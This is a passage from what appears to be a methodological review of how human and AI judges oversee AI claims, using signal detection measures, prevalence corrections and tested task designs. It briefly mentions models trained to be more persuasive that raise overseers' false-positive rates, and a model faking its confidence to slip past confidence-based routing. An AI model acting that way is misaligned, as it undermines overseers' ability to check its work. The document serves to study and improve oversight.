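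If one effect is significant and another is not, it does not follow that the two differ. The standard errors were about 0.06, so the gap of 0.10 between a bare recommendation and the hypothesis-driven design could be due to chance. The gap of 0.25 between a recommendation with an explanation and the hypothesis-driven design is much harder to attribute to chance. Thresholds in both recommendation groups were also lower in the ten test trials, which had no feedback, than in the ten practice trials, which had feedback. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different, so hiring experts might not remove a lean.

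Ten test trials per person is very few. If five contain the theme, one additional "present" answer can change that person's c by more than 0.2, about the size of the reported effects. Averaging over 290 people makes the group estimates usable, but the experiment can't reliably identify which individuals lean.

The second experiment, *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five AI models as overseers of restaurant recommendations. Some recommendations came with an account of how the AI had supposedly checked them. One might expect a detailed account to make an overseer more trusting, but it did the opposite. In the runs where the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the combined results, converted so that a true claim is a correct recommendation, were:

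| Account of the checking | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1% | 80% | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Concise | 50% | 1% | 75% | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Detailed | 40% | 0% | 70% | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim to have rechecked one requirement | 40% | 0% | 70% | 2.68 | +1.58 |

The overseers were already strict without an account, and detailed accounts made them stricter. Their accuracy fell by ten points, and someone who saw only that figure would probably have concluded that detailed accounts confuse overseers. With a different mix of claims, the same shift would have barely changed accuracy. If nine in ten recommendations had been wrong, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of 95 per cent without an account and 94 per cent with a detailed one.

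The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker than the table suggests. In the last two rows the overseers caught every error, so d′ depends on the log-linear correction. With one run of each task instead of three, the same perfect record would have produced a d′ of about 2.3 instead of 2.7. The evidence that exposed each error was always on the screen, which made errors easy to catch, and the paper acknowledges that better-hidden errors might give a different result. The average also hides large differences between models. Two Claude Opus models changed little, while Qwen3-Next-80B went from accepting 42 per cent of correct recommendations to 4 per cent.

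### When a "hit" means finding an error

*Beyond Accuracy* originally gives c as −0.94 and −1.58, because it counts rejecting a wrong recommendation as a hit. A reader used to the definition in which a hit is an accepted true claim would take these values for a strong lean toward "true", when the overseers were rejecting 39 and 60 per cent of the correct work and accepting almost no errors. Research on oversight often uses this coding. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI as a search for signs of risk or faulty behaviour, so that the problem is the signal. That makes sense for someone whose job is to find faults, but it reverses the meaning of three of the four basic measures:

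| Measure, when a true claim is the signal | How to get it from a study in which an error is the signal |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 minus the study's false-alarm rate |
| False-positive rate | 1 minus the study's hit rate |
| d′ | Unchanged |
| c | Change the sign |

The conversion works because z(1 − H) equals −z(H). It requires judges to accept or reject each claim, so any "not sure" answers first need to be counted as one or the other.

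Some studies that report a c don't measure belief in claims. In *Represented but misread*, a positive c means a tendency to answer that a human wrote the text. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, a hit is correct advice that a person adopts after disagreeing with it. Before comparing values, a reader should find each study's definition of a hit and check it against the raw counts. If half the claims were true and judges accepted more than half of them all, the judges leaned toward "true". A c with the wrong sign then suggests a different coding or a mistake in the formula.

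## How can results be corrected for the lean after the data are in?

Once experimenters have measured a judge's hit rate and false-positive rate, the two rates are usually enough to compare oversight methods fairly. Experimenters can also use them to estimate how many of an AI's claims are true, but the estimate is good only if the rates still hold for the new claims. The rates are little help in working out which claims are true.

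### Comparing oversight methods

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of false claims that the judge rejects. Unlike percent correct, it doesn't depend on the share of claims in the set that are true. The lenient judge, who accepts 84 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones, has a balanced accuracy of 67 per cent. The neutral judge, who accepts 69 per cent of true claims and 31 per cent of false ones, has a balanced accuracy of 69 per cent.

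In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend this measure for choosing between AI judges. In one of their examples, two judges checked 1,000 responses, 8.3 per cent of which contained a safety violation. Judge A caught 76 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57 per cent and wrongly flagged 8 per cent. B had the higher accuracy (90 against 85 per cent) because most responses were harmless, but A had the higher balanced accuracy (81 against 75 per cent).

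However, balanced accuracy depends on the judge's threshold, as does the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. In the bell-curve model, A has a d′ of about 1.8 and B about 1.6. If each judge had made the two kinds of error equally often, their balanced accuracies would have been 81 and 79 per cent. About two-thirds of A's lead therefore comes from B's stricter threshold.

Comparing methods at the same false-positive rate avoids this problem. Suppose judges using a new method accept 90 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones, while unaided judges accept 69 and 31 per cent. Their balanced accuracies are 70 and 69 per cent, so the method seems to help very little. But if the unaided judges also gave confidence ratings, the experimenter can lower the confidence required to count a claim as accepted until they too accept half of the false claims. In the earlier ratings example,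 they then accept 84 per cent of the true ones, six points fewer than the judges using the method.

This gain is only potential. The people using the new method accepted half of the false claims, and reducing false positives would still require raising their threshold, for instance by acting only on claims that judges call "surely true".

To predict what would happen in use, the experimenter can reweight the results to the base rate expected there. The share of accepted claims that are false is

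$$\frac{(1-p)F}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

where p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-positive rate. For the lenient judge, this share is 37 per cent when half of the claims are true and 6 per cent when nine in ten are. The same approach works for different kinds of mistakes. Beck and colleagues' participants, who accepted 18 per cent of mistyped figures and 69 per cent of figures that broke a counting rule, would accept 23 per cent of an AI's errors if nine-tenths were typing mistakes and 64 per cent if nine-tenths were broken rules.

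Reweighting assumes that people keep the same threshold when the base rate changes, but they often don't. If 10 of 100 claims are false, the neutral judge's rates predict about three false positives. If that judge learned the base rate and adopted the threshold that gives the most correct answers, there would be nine or ten.

### How many of the AI's claims are true?

Sometimes experimenters want to know how reliable an AI is, and have only the judges' verdicts on its claims. The share of claims that judges accept is a poor estimate, because it includes false ones. Like approval in Wen and colleagues' experiment, this share is

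$$a = pH + (1-p)F$$

Solving for p gives the true share:

$$p = \frac{a - F}{H - F}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Suppose the lenient judges, who accept 84 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones, accept 60 per cent of an AI's claims overall. The correction gives (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.84 − 0.50), so about 29 per cent of the claims are true. Out of 100 claims, the judges would accept about 25 of the 29 true ones and 35 of the 71 false ones, which adds up to 60.

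A lean toward "true" makes the accepted share too high when the true share is below F / (F + 1 − H) and too low when the true share is above it, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the lenient judges, this threshold is 76 per cent. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time would look less accurate than it is, because the true claims these judges reject would outnumber the few false ones they accept.

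The correction also magnifies random error. With 1,000 independent judgments, the accepted share of 60 per cent has a standard error of 1.5 points. Dividing by 0.34 raises this to 4.6 points, so the 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from about 20 to 38 per cent, even if the experimenter knows both rates exactly.

Usually the experimenter has only estimated them. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the full variance:

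$$\frac{1}{(H-F)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{p^2 H(1-H)}{N_T} + \frac{(1-p)^2 F(1-F)}{N_F}\right]$$

Here n is the number of judgments of claims whose truth is unknown, and $N_T$ and $N_F$ are the numbers of true and false claims used to measure the two rates. With 100 of each, the interval widens to between 6 and 52 per cent. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate, so judging more of the AI's claims would barely narrow the interval. Raising the number of known false claims from 100 to 1,000 would cut the margin of error from 23 to 13 percentage points.

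Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers that rate to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

Researchers now apply the correction to AI judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 87 per cent of the similar ones and wrongly called 3 per cent of the others similar. Because these rates are so far apart, dividing by the difference between them adds only about a fifth to the standard error. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people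 preferred each of six models' answers on the Chatbot Arena website, and the correction reduced the bias in all six estimates.

### Prediction-powered inference

If experts can check a random sample of the AI's own claims, prediction-powered inference is usually a more precise correction. To estimate the share of claims that are true, it starts with the share judges accepted, then adds the true share minus the accepted share in the checked sample. Suppose judges accept 60 per cent of 1,000 claims. Experts check another 200 and find that 31 per cent are true, while judges accept 62 per cent of the same 200. The difference is 31 − 62 = −31 points, so the estimate is 60 − 31 = 29 per cent.

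A refinement called PPI++ gives the judges less weight when they are unreliable:

$$\text{true share} = \text{true share in the sample} + \lambda\,(a - a_{\text{sample}})$$

where $a_{\text{sample}}$ is the accepted share in the checked sample. With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judges. The best λ here is about 0.25 for the lenient judges. For better judges, who accept 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, it is about 0.62. The next table compares the margins of error when 29 per cent of the claims are true:

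| Method | Lenient judges | Better judges |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±21 points | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.3 | ±5.2 |
| Counting the true claims in the checked sample | ±6.3 | ±6.3 |
| PPI++ | ±6.0 | ±4.5 |

An experimenter who can have 200 of the AI's claims checked learns almost as much by counting how many are true as by also using the 1,000 extra verdicts from the lenient judges.

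Real AI judges can also be too inaccurate for correction to improve on counting the human verdicts alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges predict whether people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models, and used a tenth of the human verdicts for correction. The 90 per cent intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. Counting only those 40 to 50 human verdicts would have given intervals of about 25 points. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven AI judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat direct counting. Their formula implies that a judge with equal false positive and false negative rates must be right at least 85 per cent of the time for the correction to do better.

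The Rogan-Gladen correction is still useful when the claims with known answers are not a random sample. Experimenters often construct these claims, making half of them true, because nobody can establish whether the AI's real claims are true. Counting the true claims in the constructed set would then only give the 50 per cent that the experimenter chose. Prediction-powered inference also gives a wrong estimate. The lenient judges accept 67 per cent of the evenly split set, which is 17 points too many. Subtracting 17 from the 60 per cent of real claims they accept gives 43 per cent, when the right answer is 29. Lee and colleagues found the same bias in simulations, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed accurate because it only requires the judges' two error rates to be the same on the constructed claims as on the real ones.

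### Repairing individual verdicts

We can know that 29 per cent of the claims are true without knowing which ones. Of the claims that the lenient judges accepted, 41 per cent are true, and of those they rejected, 12 per cent are. Every claim is therefore more likely false than true, so labelling them all false gives the fewest expected mistakes. To do better, the experimenter needs more information about each claim than a single yes-or-no judgment.

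Researchers can use claims with known answers to recalibrate judges' stated probabilities. Suppose judges rated some of these claims 80 per cent likely, but only 60 per cent of them were true. Recalibration replaces the 80 with 60 and adjusts the rest of the scale in the same way, usually by fitting a smooth curve. This removes an average lean, but the curve depends on the base rate. If half of the known claims were true but only 29 per cent of the new ones are, the odds of 1.5 to 1 must be multiplied by 0.29/0.71, which lowers the probability from 60 to 38 per cent. Recalibration also can't help judges tell true claims from false ones, because a false claim that they rated above a true one normally stays above it.

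When several judges assess the same claims, experimenters can estimate each judge's error rates without an answer key, using a method that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each claim as correct and calculates each judge's hit rate and false-positive rate against those verdicts. It then uses the rates to recalculate how likely each claim is to be true, and alternates between the two calculations until the estimates stop changing.

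The method can correct for leniency. A lenient judge says "true" for 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones, so a "true" is weak evidence that multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.84/0.50, or 1.68. A "false" is stronger evidence and multiplies those odds by 0.16/0.50, or 0.32. If half of all claims are true, and two lenient judges accept a claim that a third rejects, the odds that it is true are 1.68 × 1.68 × 0.32, or about 0.9 to 1. The claim is slightly more likely false than true, even though the majority accepted it.

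This assumes that judges' mistakes are independent of one another once we know whether a claim is true, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) spells out. We also can't tell from the votes which of the two groups of claims is the true one. The paper chooses the answer that agrees with the majority of judges, which would be wrong if the majority were usually mistaken.

### Why more judges don't remove a shared lean

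Suppose 50 of 100 claims are true and judges accept 90 per cent of them. Judges also accept 90 per cent of the 20 most persuasive false claims, but only 20 per cent of the other 30. The real false-positive rate is 48 per cent. But because the votes on the persuasive false claims follow the same pattern as the votes on true ones, Dawid and Skene's method would produce estimates of 70 true claims and a 20 per cent false-positive rate. Adding judges would reduce the uncertainty around these estimates without correcting them.

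Averaging has the same limit. If every judge's stated probability is 15 points too high, so is the average of 1,000 judges.

A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit of adding judges runs out. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, then k judges are worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of questions and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy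 closed at most 11 per cent of such gaps.

Human annotators scored higher on Kohli's measure of independence. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 such annotators, so a mistake that most of them shared couldn't count as an error. Tests based on agreement have a similar problem. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) approves an AI as a substitute for a human rater if replacing the rater with it hardly lowers agreement within the panel, so an AI that shared the raters' lean could pass easily.

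Using different AI models as judges has limited benefit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families under the same prompt did not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. One result was statistically significant when the analysis treated their 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers as independent, but not when it treated each pair as a single observation.

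An answer key is therefore more useful than additional judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, with a fixed budget for checked answers, recalibrating the whole panel usually worked better than using the answers to drop the least accurate judges.

### When the error rates have changed

All of these corrections can go wrong if judges make different errors on the new claims. Suppose a developer trains a more persuasive model, and the judges' false-positive rate rises from 50 to 58 per cent without anyone noticing. If they still accept 60 per cent of its claims, the true share is (0.60 − 0.58) / (0.84 − 0.58), or about 8 per cent, and the old rates would still give 29. The result is very sensitive to this one number:

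| False-positive rate | True share implied by 60% acceptance | Factor by which the division multiplies the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 29% | 2.9 |
| 55% | 17% | 3.4 |
| 58% | 8% | 3.8 |
| 60% | 0% | 4.2 |

An eight-point rise is modest compared with the rises of 18 to 24 points that Wen and colleagues measured after training, although that training may have been unusual.

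The error can also make a more persuasive model look more accurate. If the new model is right as often as the old one, on 29 per cent of claims, the higher false-positive rate raises acceptance from 60 to 66 per cent. An experimenter who corrected this with the old rates would report that 46 per cent of the new model's claims were true, which is 17 points too high.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this sort with AI judges. Two judges marked biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12 to 13 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and neither corrected estimate's interval included zero. The judges were much worse at telling right from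 wrong in Gemma's answers. Their hit rate exceeded their false-positive rate by 9 to 18 points for Gemma, compared with 38 to 53 points for Qwen.

When Fiedler measured the rates separately for each model, the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate samples correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's gap between hit rate and false-positive rate, and the difference between the two gaps, both with confidence intervals. This check can still miss a problem, as in mathematics, where the gaps were not clearly different but the shared correction put Gemma six to nine points behind even though the models were almost equal.

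Rates can also change with the topic or the judges. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies about COVID-19, mainstream judges sided with a wrong consultant much more often than sceptics did, so rates from one group would mislead an experimenter who recruited the other. If experimenters can't measure the rates again, Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values. The share of claims that judges accept rules out some of these values. Apart from sampling error, if judges accept 60 per cent of claims and have a hit rate of 84 per cent, their false-positive rate can't be above 60 per cent, because the share of true claims would be negative. But if the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 71 per cent down to zero.

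If judges accept true and false claims equally often, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is zero. Judges who accept 60 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones will accept 60 per cent of any set, whether all of its claims are true or none are. Recalibrating their verdicts would assign every claim the same probability, the base rate. The experimenter would have to learn that rate from another source.

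## Which changes to the judge's task reduce false positives?

Experimenters can change the task so that judges make fewer mistakes, instead of correcting for the mistakes afterwards. Few of the changes tested so far clearly make people better at telling true claims from false ones. Most seem to make judges stricter, or more willing to follow the AI.

### Better judgment or fewer acceptances?

Suppose a change to the task cuts the neutral judge's false-positive rate from 31 to 16 per cent. If the judge still accepts 69 per cent of true claims, the change has raised d′ from 1 to 1.5. If the judge now accepts only 50 per cent of true claims, d′ is still 1 and the threshold has moved from 0 to 0.5. A stricter threshold can be useful, but experimenters can get one without a new method by acting only on claims that judges call "surely true".

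Studies of AI assistance often report people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, instead of reporting hit and false-positive rates. When there are only two possible answers, these accuracies show how often people agreed with the AI's right and wrong verdicts, and we can calculate d′ and c from those two rates. But this d′ and c measure reliance on the AI, not a lean toward "true". If the AI wrongly calls a true statement false, a person who agrees with it rejects a true claim.

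### Showing the AI's evidence without its verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work help people. The Google DeepMind study used 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. For each sentence, the fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

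They then divided people into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time:

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
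| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 39% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 36% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 56% | about 0.9 | about −0.6 |

The 56 per cent is an estimate that assumes overall accuracy stayed at the unassisted group's 69.3 per cent, since Jain and colleagues found no significant change. They did find that people who saw the reasoning and verdict made significantly more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

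These figures suggest that quotations and search results alone made people better judges, while adding the AI's reasoning and verdict mainly made them more willing to follow the AI. This is plausible because an AI can find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the example of the baby's blood, the AI might quote a sentence about lost stomach acid and then answer "too acidic", but someone who saw only the quotation could reach the right answer.

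Showing the verdict together with the AI's confidence also led to over-reliance. People who saw only the search results, or two opposing cases written by the AI, did about as well as people without help, whether the AI was right or wrong. They may have ignored the material, especially the opposing cases, which were twice as long as the next longest version.

The evidence for showing quotations is weaker than the table suggests. Accuracy with quotations was 73.3 per cent, a significant improvement (p = .023), but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 19 per cent. The size of the gain is also unclear, between about four and six points, because the unassisted group's accuracy was 69.3 per cent overall but about 67 when calculated from the first row of the table.

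*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) instead showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and deception, and the researchers again chose those on which the AI was least confident. On the 122 questions used for the results, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 per cent.

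Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 when it was wrong, and only the first increase was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' sense means doing worse with help than without it, and people did no worse on the AI's mistakes. We would expect a smaller gain if the help was simply less useful when the AI's preferred answer was wrong. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

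We can't calculate d′ here. Many questions had several options or required a written answer, so a person who got one wrong may not have accepted the AI's answer.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Experimenters can also change which claims people judge. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The AI alone was right on 87.7 per cent of all sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6 per cent. Dividing the work raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent, because people did better than the AI on the low-confidence sentences (71.3 against 60.5 per cent). When people also saw search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

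Some of that last gain may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could join the round with quotations. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the result a little.

Routing only the doubtful cases to judges gives them a much better reason to check the AI's verdicts, because they should trust it less on those cases. A judge with d′ = 1 who knows that the AI is right 87.7 per cent of the time, and who tries to get the most answers right, will accept 93 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts. If the AI is right only 60.5 per cent of the time on the claims the judge sees, that share falls to 47 per cent.

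When people review only the sentences the AI is less confident about, nobody checks the rest. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it made about 236 mistakes, of which 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125, more than half, went through without review. Routing by confidence misses the mistakes an AI makes confidently, and it would be a poor safeguard against a model that could fake its confidence.

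Xu and colleagues gained much less from routing. Across 952 questions, the best version was right 69.3 per cent of the time and the AI alone 68.9 per cent. The study was far too small to detect such a small difference. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the AI's confidence did not identify those questions well. On the three sets of questions about deception, which are the most like those a safety evaluator would ask, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

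Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for the best way to divide fact-checking between people and an AI. Their participants judged statements based on Wikipedia, of which 65 per cent were true, and could search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70 per cent of the statements rated 70 per cent likely were in fact true. They used a first experiment with 1,501 people to predict which arrangements would work best, then tested five of them in a second:

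| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide after seeing one of three coarse probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without seeing its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest after seeing its estimate | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3 per cent. Dividing the statements between people and the AI therefore helped, but showing people the AI's estimate for each statement they judged added almost nothing.

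When people saw every estimate, they did worse than the AI on statements it was confident about. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate and too much to what they had found or remembered themselves. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues also overestimated what they knew. People also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided.

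The five arrangements are compared only on accuracy, which doesn't show which of them let through the fewest false statements. We can work out the false positive rate for the first experiment, in which people saw every estimate. Participants accepted 69.6 per cent of statements and were right on 73.5 per cent, so they must have accepted about 83 per cent of the true ones and 44 per cent of the false ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a threshold (c) of about −0.4. At that sensitivity, with 65 per cent of statements true, a threshold of about −0.6 would give the most correct answers, so participants were on average slightly stricter than that.

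The arrangement with the highest accuracy may be bad for oversight. It accepts a statement automatically when the AI rates it more than 69 per cent likely to be true. The average probability in that range was about 81 per cent, so nearly one in five of these accepted statements is false, and no person sees them. If accepting a false statement were ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold for automatic acceptance should be 91 per cent.

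Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o. The most accurate arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They assumed that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

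If people judge a claim before they see the AI's answer, the answer can't influence their judgment. Someone then has to combine that judgment with the AI's, and the original judge may not be the best choice, because people tend to stick with what they have already said.

Berger and colleagues tested an alternative called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them. The result is the majority view of two people and an AI.

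If people are right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the first person and the AI are both right in 56 per cent of cases. In another 24 per cent only the AI is right, and the second person agrees with it in 70 per cent of those, which adds 16.8 percentage points. In 14 per cent only the first person is right, and the second person's agreement adds 9.8 points. The tree is therefore right 82.6 per cent of the time, more often than either a person or the AI alone.

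The first person could instead see the AI's answer as advice. If people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer as often as those in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets (34 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong), the first person would be right 75.4 per cent of the time. They would do worse than the AI because they would ignore too much of its good advice.

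In practice the advantage was smaller, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by pairing people who had already judged the same cases without AI. The tree beat advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, and did worse in three, all from a task in which unaided people were barely better than chance. The tree needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

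For reducing false positives, the result is less encouraging. Where the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice, but where the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the method followed the AI this often:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person receives the AI's advice | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | +0.6 |
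| Second person decides independently | 71% | 53% | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Judges distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones almost equally well with the tree and with advice. They get more cases right with the tree because they agree with the AI more readily, and the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. Advice is better if agreeing with a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

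An overseer could keep the independent judgments but accept the AI's answer only when a person has reached it alone. The overseer would then accept a false answer only when that person made the same mistake. Unaided people were 17 points more accurate than the tree on the cases the AI got wrong, and 16 points less accurate on the others. This rule would therefore also reject many right answers, unless someone more skilled reviewed the disagreements. Berger and colleagues similarly recommend using the best judges as tiebreakers, because they are needed for only a minority of cases.

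### Warning people about false claims

Warning judges that the AI can deceive them may make them doubt everything, as happened in an experiment that Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) report in *Echoes of Doubt*. Of 897 Canadian adults, some watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, some watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the rest watched no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether the event had happened. Four items were genuine and four were false ones made with AI.

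The odds that a participant would call an item fake were 16 per cent higher after the disinformation video than without a video, which is a difference of about four percentage points. The increase was similar for genuine and false news. Average d′ was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the warning, so people could barely tell the two kinds of news apart in either case. The average threshold rose from 0.07 to 0.22. (The paper gives these values with a minus sign, because it uses negative numbers for a lean toward "fake".)

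This evidence suggests that the warning made people slightly stricter but no more discerning. Even the shift in threshold is uncertain, because the analysis that found it treated each participant's eight ratings as independent. When the researchers compared participants' individual thresholds, the groups did not differ significantly.

The video probably failed to improve judgment because it contained no advice on how to recognise false news. Warnings that include such advice may do better. Tulin and colleagues describe research by Guess and colleagues (2020) in which people came to believe both genuine and false news less, but their belief in false news fell more, so they became better at telling the two apart.

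Participants in the Canadian experiment called only 46 per cent of items genuine, although half were, so they had no truth bias for a warning to correct. A warning might have more effect on judges who trust an AI because it is usually right.

In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) tested inoculation, which means warning people about misleading messages in advance and giving them arguments or habits of thought to resist those messages. The researchers wrote six short texts, including one that described the agreement among climate scientists and one that asked readers to judge information by its factual accuracy. The 6,816 participants then read 20 real messages containing climate disinformation, and later sorted true statements about the climate from false ones.

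Reading the disinformation made people worse at this sorting task by 0.14 standard deviations. Five of the six inoculations made people more motivated to resist persuasion, but the inoculations gave almost no protection on any outcome. A judge can therefore become more motivated to resist deception without getting better at detecting attempts at it.

The sorting result combines true and false statements, so it can't show whether an inoculation changed the threshold. If people had rejected more false statements and more true ones, the two changes could have cancelled out. Many participants also already had firm opinions about climate change, which makes it different from most questions in oversight experiments.

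### Practice, feedback and planted errors

Practice produced one of the largest improvements in Jain and colleagues' study. When they returned to the same pool of raters for a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, a bigger change than any form of AI help produced on the difficult sentences. However, the study had no comparison group without practice, and the raters who came back may have been the better or more motivated ones. The gain is in overall accuracy, so it could include a change in the raters' threshold.

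The practised raters no longer benefited from the AI's quotations. Seeing its full output, including the verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than they were when working alone. An oversight method that helps beginners can therefore harm experienced raters, and testing it only on new recruits won't show this.

Agarwal and colleagues told all their participants after each claim whether they had judged it correctly, but accuracy changed little over 30 or 40 statements. Bowman and colleagues' participants also improved very little with feedback. Each Wikipedia statement concerned a different fact, so knowing the answer to one was little help with the next. Feedback might teach more when the same kinds of mistake recur, as when Beck and colleagues' participants were confused by the rules for counting emissions.

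Feedback can more easily change the judge's threshold, as it did in the blood-cell experiment that Epping and colleagues analysed. An experimenter could change it deliberately by planting claims known to be false among those the AI actually made.

When an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge with d′ = 1 who maximises accuracy accepts about 96 per cent of its false claims. If the experimenter adds 50 false claims to every 100 real ones, only 60 per cent of the mixture is true, and the same judge should accept about 46 per cent of the false ones. Among the 100 real claims, the judge would then catch about five of the ten false ones but would also reject about 16 true ones, up from fewer than one.

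This improvement comes entirely from the change in threshold. Real judges would probably adjust their threshold less than the model predicts, and only if they noticed the planted errors, so the experimenter should tell them about each one afterwards.

Planted claims could also improve sensitivity by teaching judges what the AI's mistakes look like, if they resemble those mistakes closely enough. Beck and colleagues' participants, who caught most mistyped numbers but few broken counting rules, would learn little from practising on mistyped numbers. Even if planting errors doesn't change how judges perform, it lets the experimenter keep measuring their false-positive rate, though only for the kind of error planted.

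### How to ask the question

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, makes judges accept more claims when they are asked "Is this claim true?" and fewer when they are asked "Does this claim contain an error?"

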